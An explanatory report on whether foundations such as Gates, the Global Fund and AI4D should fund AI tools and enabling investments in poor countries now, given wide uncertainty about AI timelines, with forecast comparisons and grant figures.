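# Funding AI tools for health, farming and education in poor countries as a hedge across AI timelines

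## What does it mean to fund AI tools as a hedge across AI timelines?

Some large charitable funders, led by the Gates Foundation, pay for artificial intelligence (AI) products that help health workers, farmers and teachers in poor countries. These funders don't know when AI will change the world enough to upset their other plans, and forecasters disagree about that date by decades. The grants can be seen as a hedge, meaning spending that partly protects a funder against being wrong about the date.

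A funder with $10 million to give away this year could buy insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect families from malaria. It could also pay for AI software that checks a nurse's notes during a consultation and flags likely mistakes, for building up a country's capacity to run clinical trials, or for AI safety research, which tries to stop powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. How these four options rank depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, which nobody knows. If AI starts producing hundreds of good new drugs in 2029, trial capacity will be scarce and valuable, and clinic software from 2027 may already be out of date. If nothing like that happens before 2060, the software could be useful for years, and some of the safety research may have come too soon to help.

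### Terms

Transformative AI is AI with civilisation-wide effects. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) suggests some markers: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. AI timelines are estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Early arrival means within about five years, and late arrival means in about fifteen years or more.

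Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are all the countries below the World Bank's high-income threshold, so the label covers both Malawi and Brazil. An AI tool is a product that uses AI directly to deliver a service in these countries, such as a diagnostic aid, a farm advice chatbot or a tutor. An enabling investment pays for the data, connectivity, trial sites, regulators and trained staff that AI needs in order to help people. The clinic aid in the example is a tool, and the trial capacity is an enabling investment. A tool loses its value when a newer general model does the same job better or more cheaply, whereas a competent drug regulator is useful whichever company has the best model.

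### Hedges, robust options and bets

A hedge is spending that does well in the scenarios where the rest of a funder's portfolio does badly, so whether a grant is a hedge depends on what else the funder supports. Suppose a foundation spends most of its money on safety research for AI systems it expects by 2030. If transformative AI comes in 2055, much of that research will have been about the wrong systems. A ten-year programme to train malaria researchers in Tanzania would do the most good if AI came that late, so it is a hedge for this foundation. A foundation that already funds only medical training would not be hedging by adding the programme, because it would be buying more of what it already has.

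A robust option does acceptably in every plausible scenario, whether or not it offsets other losses. Bed nets come close to this. A net protects a family for a few years after delivery, so its benefit to them depends little on whether transformative AI comes in 2035 or 2060.

A bet pays off in one scenario and loses in the others. A funder that cancels a six-year vaccine trial because it expects AI to design a better vaccine by 2029 is making such a bet. If AI takes longer, children go without either vaccine in the meantime.

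This example uses invented numbers to show how a hedge differs from a robust option. It measures the good done in arbitrary units and ignores the middle stretch of years.

| Spending | Good done if AI comes early | Good done if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research (most of the portfolio) | 100 | 20 |
| Training malaria researchers (hedge) | 5 | 40 |
| Bed nets (robust option) | 20 | 20 |

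Suppose the foundation thinks early arrival is 80% likely and can afford only one addition to its safety research. The training programme is worth 12 units on average (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40), and the nets are worth 20. With the nets, the foundation ends up with 120 units in the early world and 40 in the late one. With the training programme, it gets 105 and 60. The hedge therefore gives up 8 units on average in exchange for 20 more in the late world, which is the worse case. A pension fund has an obvious reason to accept that trade, but it is less obvious that a charity does, since someone who just wants the most good done in expectation would buy the nets.

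That conclusion depends on the 80% chance of early arrival. If the chance is below about 57%, the training programme also does better on average, so hedging doesn't reduce the expected benefit.

### Why a timeline should be a distribution

This kind of reasoning needs a probability, which a single forecast year can't provide. Ord argues for spreading probability across a wide range of dates. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126 counting from March 2026. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five. On those numbers, late arrival is much more likely than early arrival, but both are realistic possibilities.

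He sets his estimate beside several others, and they are forecasts of different things:

| Forecaster | What the forecast is about | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (early 2025) | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
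| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a human does | Median 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038; 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

Ord gives two reasons to consider a wide range of AI timelines. First, anyone who commits to a narrow range of years assumes there is almost no chance that an equally informed colleague has the better judgment, when between equals that happens about half the time. Second, the forecasters themselves are unsure. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but in the distribution Ord reproduces, he gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. A funder who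 planned only for the most likely term would be planning for an outcome to which Kokotajlo gave about a one-in-three chance.

Kokotajlo's timelines have shortened considerably since March. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's entire research staff will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar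 work before 2028 at 35 to 65%, whereas in March Kokotajlo had given 27% for much the same milestone by 2028.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the biggest cause of the November jump. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can do little to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Still, Lifland and colleagues admit that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up this large by November a probability of under 4%. That is a reason both to think AI is moving faster than they had expected and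 to distrust any narrow forecast interval, including their new one.

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2023 forecast Ord compares with Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, has moved in the same direction on a narrower question than the date of transformative AI. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) said in March that her January predictions about software engineering were "much too conservative". The figures for Amodei, Patel and Erdil are the ones Ord had in March, and Amodei's were already a year old by then.

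Some forecasters still expect much longer timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that includes AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting world events. The superforecasters' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives the experts' median as 2050 and reports that they were forecasting AI that outperforms top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what a human costs. Lee also points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which makes it hard to tell what would count as a miss.

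Most forecasters who have published updates have moved their timelines earlier, so Ord's estimate of one in five for the next five years now looks somewhat low. The argument for a wide spread is, if anything, stronger than in March, because one serious group expects a superhuman AI researcher next year and another places AGI around mid-century.

### What AI can do, and what it has changed

The usual measure of AI capability is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent should complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. In March, Cotra, who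 works at METR, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and getting harder to measure.

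The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times behind the measure and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon may also not be equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

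Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff scored AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful, and that models fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. The newest models are closer to the required standard on the design task than models were a year ago. Only trials of the tools themselves can show whether a model can advise a nurse in rural Kenya about a feverish child, since none of these results measure that.

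Capable AI can also arrive well before its effects on society, as the record since early 2025 shows. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. For example, the panel with the mid-century medians expected this spring that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026, and by Todd's account it had reached three hours in April. But Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

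Other evidence fits the same pattern. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that AI had had no significant effect on the US labour market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best model scored 65%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 and 41 times too long when compared with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google.

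In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different and people to have to adapt a lot. He generally sees AI as a normal technology, but makes an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, which Lifland and colleagues expect soon. The disagreement over how long the gap can last is largely about whether such a discontinuity is coming and how much it would shorten the gap.

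The gap between the arrival of better models and their effects is likely to be wider in LMICs than in the United States. A district hospital can't benefit from a new model until someone has made it work in the local language, satisfied the regulator and kept the power on. A funder therefore has to consider both when better models will arrive, which determines how soon a clinic tool becomes outdated, and when AI's effects will reach the hospital, which determines how long it will still need ordinary help.

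### Four things a funder could do

With the date this uncertain, the funder with $10 million has four broad strategies.

- Defer the work. Leave the money invested and spend it once better AI makes each dollar go further. The attraction is easy to see in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, where the possible gains from rapid progress include a ten-year jump in life expectancy.
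- Continue as before. Buy the bed nets, because they work and people are dying of malaria now.
- Use AI in the work. Pay for the clinic aid, and accept that a better one may replace it.
- Prepare for a transformed world. Pay for safety research, or for trial sites and regulators, so that a country has the absorptive capacity (the skills, institutions and infrastructure) to put much more powerful AI to productive use.

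The four approaches overlap. A trial site built to test AI-designed drugs will test ordinary ones in the meantime, and an AI aid may leave a clinic with digital records and trained nurses after the software is gone. A large foundation can also follow all four approaches at once, and then it has to decide how to divide its money among them.

The Gates Foundation and other funders that use AI in this work seldom call it a hedge. They generally present AI as a way to get better health, farming and schooling sooner, and "hedge" is mostly an analyst's reading of what they do. Ord does use the word, but he is writing about efforts to make the arrival of AI go well, and he wants to hedge against the risk that it comes soon, when the world is least prepared. He suspects that the professionals already working on that problem may have gone beyond hedging to betting on early arrival. Applying the word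 to a chatbot for farmers stretches it to a case he does not discuss, and whether it fits depends on what else the funder is paying for.

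## Who pays for these tools, how much, and for what?

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation pledged to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, much more than any other funder described below. The foundation pays out about $9 billion a year, so the pledge comes to a little under 6% of its spending over those two years.

### From $100,000 grants to a $1 billion pledge

The Gates Foundation's first grants for large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text that can answer questions and hold a conversation, were small. CSDE's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Grand Challenges Funding Opportunity* (2023), a notice from a research centre at the University of Washington, lists grants of up to $100,000 per project for three months. The foundation asked for proposals in May 2023 and received more than 1,300 within two weeks, over 80% of them from low- and middle-income countries,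 according to DevelopmentAid. In August it chose nearly 50 projects in 17 countries, at a total cost of $5 million (Gates Foundation, 2023). Three months is enough time to build a chatbot and try it on some users, but finding out whether anyone's health or income improved takes longer.

Horizon1000 followed in January 2026 and is ten times as large. In *Horizon 1000* (2026), OpenAI and the foundation jointly commit $50 million in "funding, technology, and technical support" and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa by 2028. *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* (Jerving, 2026) gives the sum as "up to" $50 million and lists Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the countries to follow Rwanda. That is no more than $50,000 per clinic, including the partners' own valuation of the technology and staff time.

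GeekWire reported that the software is meant to help with patient intake, triage, referrals and follow-up, and to give health workers reliable medical information in local languages. Bill Gates, who called the $50 million "just the beginning", described at Davos how a visit might go. A patient tells an AI application what is wrong before coming in, the doctor gets a summary, the software transcribes the consultation, and the patient can ask it questions afterwards at home.

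In May 2026 the foundation and Anthropic announced a $200 million partnership over four years. Anthropic says it will cover health, life sciences, education and "economic mobility", with the largest part going to health in LMICs. Some of the work produces tools, such as literacy and numeracy apps for sub-Saharan Africa and India, and some supports research and disease modelling. Researchers will use Anthropic's Claude models to screen possible vaccines and therapies for polio, HPV and pre-eclampsia, and the foundation's disease modellers will use them to make malaria and tuberculosis forecasts easier for non-specialists to use. The partnership also pays for career guidance and portable skills records in the United States, so not all of the $200 million is for poor countries.

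The foundation announced the $1 billion four months later. *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (allAfrica, 2026) gives the foundation's rough percentages, and *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* (Pollard, Associated Press, 2026) gives matching dollar amounts.

| Field | Share | Over two years | Stated uses |
|---|---|---|---|
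| Health | 40% | About $400 million | Diagnostics, support for clinical decisions, maternal and newborn care, discovery of drugs and vaccines |
| Education | 40% | About $400 million | AI tutoring and teaching tools, in the United States and abroad |
| Agriculture | 10% | About $100 million | Advice fitted to a smallholder's soil, weather and crops |
| Digital foundation | 10% | About $100 million | Mainly datasets in languages that current models handle badly |

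Both accounts rely on the foundation's own announcement, so their agreement confirms only the plan, not how the foundation will spend the money. The amount for LMICs is also unclear, because the education share covers American classrooms too. If all of that share stayed in the United States and everything else went abroad, LMICs would get about $600 million. The true figure is probably higher, but the announcement doesn't give enough detail to calculate it.

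The hundredfold rise from $5 million in 2023 to about $500 million a year overstates the growth in funding, because the $5 million was a single call for proposals and the new figure covers several of the foundation's programmes. It is also unclear how much of the $1 billion is new. The foundation said the money would help scale up the work of existing partners, but did not say whether the total includes its share of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals, so adding the three headline figures could count some money twice.

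### How large the pledge is for the foundation

In January, the Gates Foundation (2026) set its annual payout at $9 billion and capped running costs at $1.25 billion of that. If the AI spending is spread evenly, it comes to $500 million a year, about 6.5% of what is left for programmes.

AI's share of the foundation's budget is about three times as large in education and farming as in health. About 70% of the budget, or $6.3 billion a year, goes to global health, and the $200 million a year for health AI is about 3% of that. The other 30%, or $2.7 billion a year, goes largely to education in the United States and agriculture in LMICs. AI for education and farming will take about $250 million a year, or roughly 9% of the $2.7 billion.

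These proportions affect whether the AI grants are a hedge. The rest of the foundation's portfolio is mostly vaccines, polio eradication, maternal health and similar work, and $500 million a year could make up for only a small part of a serious loss there. But Pollard reports that Gates promised in August that "all of our work" would take full advantage of AI, and a vaccine programme that uses AI throughout will be hard to classify as either AI or non-AI work.

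Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, told Pollard that the sum was a "tiny proportion" of what the technology companies spend on commercial products. Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, reports that Suzman expects it to grow but doesn't think efficiencies from AI can make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. For comparison, the funder Coefficient Giving has committed the same amount, $1 billion, to charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends.

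### Cash, credits and staff time

The $200 million Anthropic partnership combines grant funding, programme design and expertise from the Gates Foundation with Anthropic's usage credits and help from its technical staff, according to Quartz, which cites Reuters. A usage credit is a prepaid allowance, valued in dollars, for running a company's AI models.

Neither partner has said how much of the $200 million is cash. The partnership will make about $37 million in grants a year if $150 million is cash, or about $12 million a year if $50 million is.

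Credits are worth less to most charities than the same amount of money. With $100,000 in cash, a clinic network can hire a nurse, buy phones or pay whichever AI company is cheapest. With $100,000 in credits, it can only run queries on the donor's models, and if it needs just $20,000 worth, it can't use the other $80,000. Credits may also cost the donor a good deal less than their stated value, which is normally the price a customer would pay for the same queries.

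Another drawback is dependence on one supplier. The Agency Fund's *Agency Fund Accelerator* describes a year spent helping eight nonprofits build AI tools. It reports that the organisations that compared several technical set-ups were better placed to expand affordably than those that assumed the most advanced model was best. A charity with free credits from one company has less reason to make that comparison. When the credits run out, it has to start paying or rebuild its tool around something cheaper.

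Staff time is even harder to price. A few weeks with an engineer who knows the model well could be worth more to a small nonprofit than a large cash grant, if the engineer can solve its problem. It could also be worth very little, and the dollar value in a press release will be the same in either case.

The contributions can still be useful and sincere. A tool that answers millions of questions needs a lot of computing, and a charity that would have bought it anyway can treat credits almost as cash. Anthropic plans to release crop datasets, benchmarks and other materials from the partnership publicly, and Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, told Reuters that the African-language datasets would be open to all developers. Rival companies could then use them too, which a firm would not choose if it cared only about locking in customers.

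Still, the companies giving the credits also sell the product, and a health ministry that builds its systems around one model may become a paying customer. Gates also has financial ties to the technology industry. In August he acknowledged a "potential bias" but said that profit does not motivate his views. As one remedy, he has suggested a public ranking of AI companies by their generosity, like the one his foundation funds for drug companies. The ranking would need a common way to value credits and staff time, because otherwise it would favor companies that put the highest prices on their own contributions.

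The Agency Fund, which supports nonprofits in poor countries, shows how funders could report this more clearly. Its accelerator, run with OpenAI and the Center for Global Development, offered each organisation $500,000, up to $100,000 in OpenAI credits, and advice from engineers and behavioural scientists, which was not given a dollar value. Because the credits are listed separately, readers who think they are worth less than their face value can adjust the total.

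### What a single grant buys

The Gates Foundation's public database of committed grants lists individual awards, which are more concrete than the pledges. Two from July 2026 show the range.

The Gates Foundation granted Fab AI, a Geneva organisation, $3,999,622 over 29 months (*Fab AI Foundation*, 2026). Fab AI will adapt small open-source models for classrooms in sub-Saharan Africa and help build up local education technology firms. Others can download and modify such models and run them cheaply, in some cases without a good internet connection. The grant is partly for a tool and partly an enabling investment, because the firms could build products with whatever models exist in 2029.

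The Gates Foundation's *International Food Policy Research Institute* (2026) entry lists $2,540,322 over 48 months to "build rigorous evidence" on generative AI for farm advice in Africa and Asia. This is an enabling investment. It doesn't directly give farmers a new product, but governments need such evidence to decide which services deserve public money. An evaluation fund called EVAH plays a similar role for health tools.

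| Grant | Amount | Length | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenges project, 2023 | Up to $100,000 | 3 months | About $33,000 |
| Fab AI Foundation, 2026 | $3,999,622 | 29 months | About $138,000 |
| International Food Policy Research Institute, 2026 | $2,540,322 | 48 months | About $53,000 |

The grants have become longer as well as larger, which suits research, but AI models change quickly. The farm advice study runs until about July 2030, when any model it tests in its first year will be several generations old. Its findings on whether farmers trust and act on advice from a phone could remain valid for much longer than its findings on how accurate the advice was.

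### Other funders

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has put about $170 million over four years into tuberculosis screening that uses AI, including mobile devices, its executive director Peter Sands told the same Davos audience. That is more than three times the ceiling for Horizon1000, but part of it bought equipment, so it isn't comparable with a grant for software alone. The screening gets far less attention than Horizon1000, perhaps because its software reads scans and doesn't hold conversations. Sands said the software replaced nobody in refugee camps in Chad, because "there were no radiologists".

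By contrast, Britain and Canada's AI for Development (AI4D) programme is mostly enabling investment. *AI for Development* (2025), a review by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), puts its budget at £63.6 million for April 2024 to March 2029, of which Britain pays £53 million and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) the rest. IDRC gives the total as more than 100 million Canadian dollars, which seems to be the same money. AI4D has set up three hubs that advise governments on AI policy and 12 research labs at public universities in 11 African countries. Its grantees helped to draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa.

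Few people used an AI product through AI4D in its first year. The review lists 1,100 beneficiaries and one innovation that had reached scale, a service from the Kenyan maternal health group Jacaranda Health that dates from an earlier phase. The ministry still gave its own programme an A+, largely for hitting the targets it had set for a start-up year. That isn't unreasonable for a programme that trains researchers and advises regulators, but the score is weak evidence of whether the spending will improve anyone's life. According to the review, the first evidence on better AI policy should come in 2026/27.

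The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation made 149 grants worth more than $75 million in 2025, an average of about $500,000 each. *McGovern Foundation's AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (Cheney, 2025) reports that the recipients were in 13 countries and included Digital Green, which makes a farm advice chatbot, and Direct Relief, which uses machine learning to forecast needs in humanitarian medicine. Only part of the total is for services in low- and middle-income countries. The foundation also supported a United Nations office that is planning centres to narrow the gap in access to AI.

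The Agency Fund's accelerator is much smaller, at around $4 million in cash if all eight organisations received the standard $500,000. Its grantees' experience shows that much of the cost of an AI tool can come from work outside the model itself. Jacaranda Health built a telephone service that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili and Sheng, a Kenyan dialect. It first had to retrain its Swahili speech software, which cut the share of words the system got wrong from 89% to 15%. Noora Health built an assistant that drafts replies to questions from patients' families. Nurses check the drafts before sending them, and Noora found that the quality of the drafts depended heavily on the medical reference material the assistant used.

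The OpenAI Foundation is separate from the company and owns about a quarter of it, according to Gates. In September 2026 it announced $60 million to bring AI weather forecasts to 100 million smallholder farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer (OpenAI Foundation, *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). The budget is plausible because a forecast for a million people costs little more to make than one for a thousand, and AI has made forecasts much cheaper to produce. Getting a forecast to a farmer's phone is also much easier than changing what the farmer plants.

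Other money from the OpenAI Foundation stays in the United States. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists OCHIN, for example, which supports health care sites across 42 states. The Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation have also announced $50 million to help cities use AI in public services. Cities anywhere can take part, so some of the money may reach LMICs, but the funders haven't stated a share.

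### The commitments side by side

The same few organisations appear on several of these lists. Digital Green has support from McGovern, the Agency Fund's accelerator and the OpenAI Foundation. Precision Development, another farm advice group, is on two of the lists, and Jacaranda Health has backing from both the accelerator and AI4D. AI4D and the Gates Foundation also put £8 million into a joint hub for African languages. Both belong to the AI4D Funders Collaborative, which advertises a commitment of more than $100 million, though this may consist largely of money its members have already announced. A total for the whole field would therefore be misleading. Having many funders also spreads the risk less than one might expect, because a failure at Digital Green would affect three of them at once.

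The last column of the table below classifies each commitment by its stated purpose. Most of the recent money is for tools, and among the larger programmes only AI4D is mainly an enabling investment.

| Funder | Sum | Period | Form | Purpose | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates Foundation, Grand Challenges | $5 million | Three-month projects, 2023 | Cash | Nearly 50 LLM projects in 17 countries | AI tool, mostly at the trial stage |
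| Gates Foundation and OpenAI, Horizon1000 | Up to $50 million | 2026 to 2028 | Cash, technology and technical support | AI support for 1,000 African clinics | AI tool |
| Gates Foundation and Anthropic | $200 million | Four years from May 2026 | Cash, credits and staff time | Health, research, education and farming, partly in the US | Both |
| Gates Foundation, September pledge | At least $1 billion | Two years from September 2026 | Planned spending, with no breakdown by form | Health, education, farming and language data, partly in the US | Mostly AI tools; at least 10% enabling |
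| Global Fund | About $170 million | Four years to January 2026 | Programme funding, including devices | Tuberculosis screening | AI tool |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | More than $75 million | 2025 | Cash | 149 grants in 13 countries | Both |
| UK and Canada, AI4D | £63.6 million | April 2024 to March 2029 | Cash | University labs, policy hubs, data and skills | Mostly enabling |
| Agency Fund accelerator | $500,000 per organisation, plus up to $100,000 in credits | One year from January 2025 | Cash, credits and staff time | Chatbots and assistants in health, farming and education | AI tool |
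| OpenAI Foundation | $60 million | Three years from September 2026 | Cash to six organisations | Weather and crop disease forecasts for 100 million farmers | AI tool |

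## Why fund this work now instead of waiting for better AI?

Much of this money will pay for AI tools that newer models may soon outdo. Believing that transformative AI is close could lead a funder either to leave the money invested until better AI arrives or to spend it now on programmes that bring benefits quickly.

### The case for waiting

Treating children for intestinal worms pays off slowly. A healthier child may learn more at school and earn more as an adult, so much of the hoped-for benefit comes decades after the pills. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about doing the most good with one's money and career), argues that anyone who expects transformative AI within about ten years, and expects it to go well, should be much less enthusiastic about programmes whose benefits take this long.

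Suppose, using invented numbers, that deworming raises a worker's pay by 8%, from $1,000 a year to $1,080, and AI then multiplies everyone's pay by ten. If the 8% carries over, the worker gains $800 a year, the same proportion of income as before. If the gain stays at $80, it is 0.8% of the new income and makes roughly a tenth as much difference to the worker's life. If machines do all the work and people live on a share of the proceeds, the gain may vanish. The forum author would expect less from deworming even if the 8% did carry over, because it is hard to predict what a programme will achieve in such a different economy.

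New vaccines and cures could have a similar effect on health programmes. A ten-year project to train malaria specialists loses most of its value if a cheap and fully effective vaccine reaches the country in year four. Unspent money also grows, and at a 5% return, $10 million becomes about $12.8 million in five years. If AI has doubled what each dollar achieves by then, the funder can do about two and a half times as much good as today.

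That calculation only works in a narrow range of futures, though, where AI makes aid far more productive without making most of it unnecessary. If AI brings rapid growth and cures to poor countries, there may be few malaria deaths left for the $12.8 million to prevent. If AI falls well short of that, the funder will have waited five years for a modest gain.

People who take short timelines seriously tend to recommend moving money from slow programmes to fast ones, not holding on to it. Pain relief is a fast programme, since it helps a patient this year and then stops. Suppose it does 10 units of good, and a slow programme of the same cost does 2 units a year for 20 years, or 40 in all. If transformative AI arrives after three years and wipes out any later benefit, the slow programme does only 6 units, so pain relief is the better choice. But a funder who thinks there is a 50% chance of that,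 and otherwise expects the full 20 years, would still do more good on average with the slow programme, which has an expected benefit of 23 units. The funder would have to be about 88% sure of the early date before pain relief came out ahead. If the slow programme's advantage over the full 20 years were smaller, pain relief would come out ahead at a much lower probability.

Short timelines can also make it more valuable to save a life now. A person with HIV normally needs treatment for life. If AI produces a cure in 2031, five years of pills may be enough to keep that person alive until then. This works only if the cure reaches the patient, and most of the disagreement in the comments on the forum post is about how quickly AI's benefits would reach poor people.

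One commenter argued that AI would have to go well for poor people in developing countries, not just in general, to justify a change of plan, and that industrialisation and computing didn't benefit everyone equally. Another commented that the Industrial Revolution probably did more to lift people in low- and middle-income countries out of poverty than any known health programme. The first commenter agreed that it had reduced poverty, but replied that the benefits took a long time to spread. They also guessed that the people planning these programmes already assume fairly high growth, so extra growth 30 years from now might not change their results much.

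The delay matters a great deal for deworming. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 but takes until 2050 to change life in a Malawian village, a six-year-old who takes the pills this year will be 30 by then and will already have had about a decade of higher earnings.

### Gates does not doubt AI

Bill Gates does not think AI is overhyped, so he lacks one easy reason to carry on with ordinary aid. In August, he wrote in *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". He expects many jobs to disappear for good, and robots to start competing with people for some physical work by the end of the decade.

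Gates was blunter in interviews. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) quotes him calling the AI era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" from earlier technological changes, and reports that recent progress had far surpassed his expectations. Gates wrote this month in *My open letter to Congress about AI* that AI will soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with no limit to how much better it can become. "Soon" is imprecise, but it fits an early arrival much better than a late one.

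In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, Gates said that "the good stuff is moving a bit slowly" while most of the bad stuff, apart from robots, is imminent. On that view, the harms are coming anyway, so it makes sense to spend money on speeding up the benefits. This helps explain why he still pays for farm chatbots. He also wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but he doesn't expect one.

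Pollard reports that the foundation focuses more on spreading AI's benefits than on funding safeguards. Gates has promised to press governments about the dangers himself. This division of effort is odd for someone who told Axios that there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. A funder who believes that might well fund work to prevent such an outcome, in addition to lobbying.

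Gates's expectations are also hard to reconcile with some of the foundation's slower projects. In the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045*, Suzman describes research into maize and sorghum that would draw nitrogen from the air and so need less fertiliser. He thinks the crops will take at least a decade to reach farmers. The foundation's *Annual Report 2025* expresses the hope that such innovations will "keep driving progress for generations", long after its planned closure by 2045. If AI is soon better than people at most tasks, plant scientists using it may produce better crops before these are ready.

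### The foundation's reasons for acting now

The Gates Foundation's main argument, made in its *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), is that AI left to the market will be "designed by and for the richest people in the world". Suzman makes the same case in the foundation's *Principles guiding our work with AI* (2026), pointing out that a few wealthy countries have most of the data, infrastructure and money behind AI.

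This can happen without anyone intending it. A hospital group in Texas can pay a monthly fee for every doctor who uses an AI assistant, so companies compete to fit their software to Texan records and rules. A rural dispensary in Malawi can't pay, so few companies will spend money fitting a product to its treatment guidelines and the drugs it has in stock. The United Nations Development Programme's *Where the AI arc bends* describes a similar pattern between countries, in which gains build up where institutions, infrastructure and skills are already strong. It also notes that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

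Poor users benefit somewhat from AI products built for rich ones. A model trained mainly for American customers can answer a question in Swahili, and it will probably answer better next year. The market failure is therefore narrower than the foundation's slogan suggests. It is most serious for things that better general models won't provide, such as local health data, trials in local clinics and a phone signal. This supports funding enabling investments more than tools, yet the language datasets get only about a tenth of the $1 billion pledge.

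Market failure also doesn't explain why the foundation should fund this work now. Someone could agree that companies neglect Malawian clinics and still prefer to wait until 2030 and fix the problem with better models. The Gates Foundation's *Five things to know about how AI can benefit everyone* (2026), a summary of the Goalkeepers report, gives a reason not to wait. It says that decisions over the next 12 to 18 months about how people build, fund and deploy AI could determine whether its benefits spread or stay concentrated.

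The summary gives no source for the 12 to 18 months. Counted from September 2026, that period ends between September 2027 and March 2028, before the two-year pledge does. The foundation's grant to Fab AI for classroom models runs until about December 2028, and its study of farm advice runs until about July 2030. The foundation doesn't seem to take the deadline literally, and Gates writes in the Goalkeepers report that no one knows what the world will look like in five or ten years.

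Still, some early choices probably last. A health ministry that puts its patient records into one company's system in 2027 may find it expensive to leave in 2032. A regulator's first rules for clinical AI may shape the products that companies offer for years. The choice of model matters less, because companies replace models often and can add a missing language later if someone has collected the data. So the claim that early decisions matter is more convincing for contracts, rules and institutions than for any particular chatbot.

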